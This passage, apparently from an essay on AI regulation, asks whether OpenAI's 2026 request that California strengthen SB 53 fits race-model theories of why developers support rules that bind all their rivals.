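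OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 doesn't fit the simple version of the theory. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have wanted to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face attack. It was also about to spend more on safeguards anyway, and a stricter law would make its rivals do the same. The race models and Puller's argument both predict that a developer in this position will ask for rules that cover everyone. OpenAI's request doesn't show whether it would also support a rule that costs it more than its rivals.
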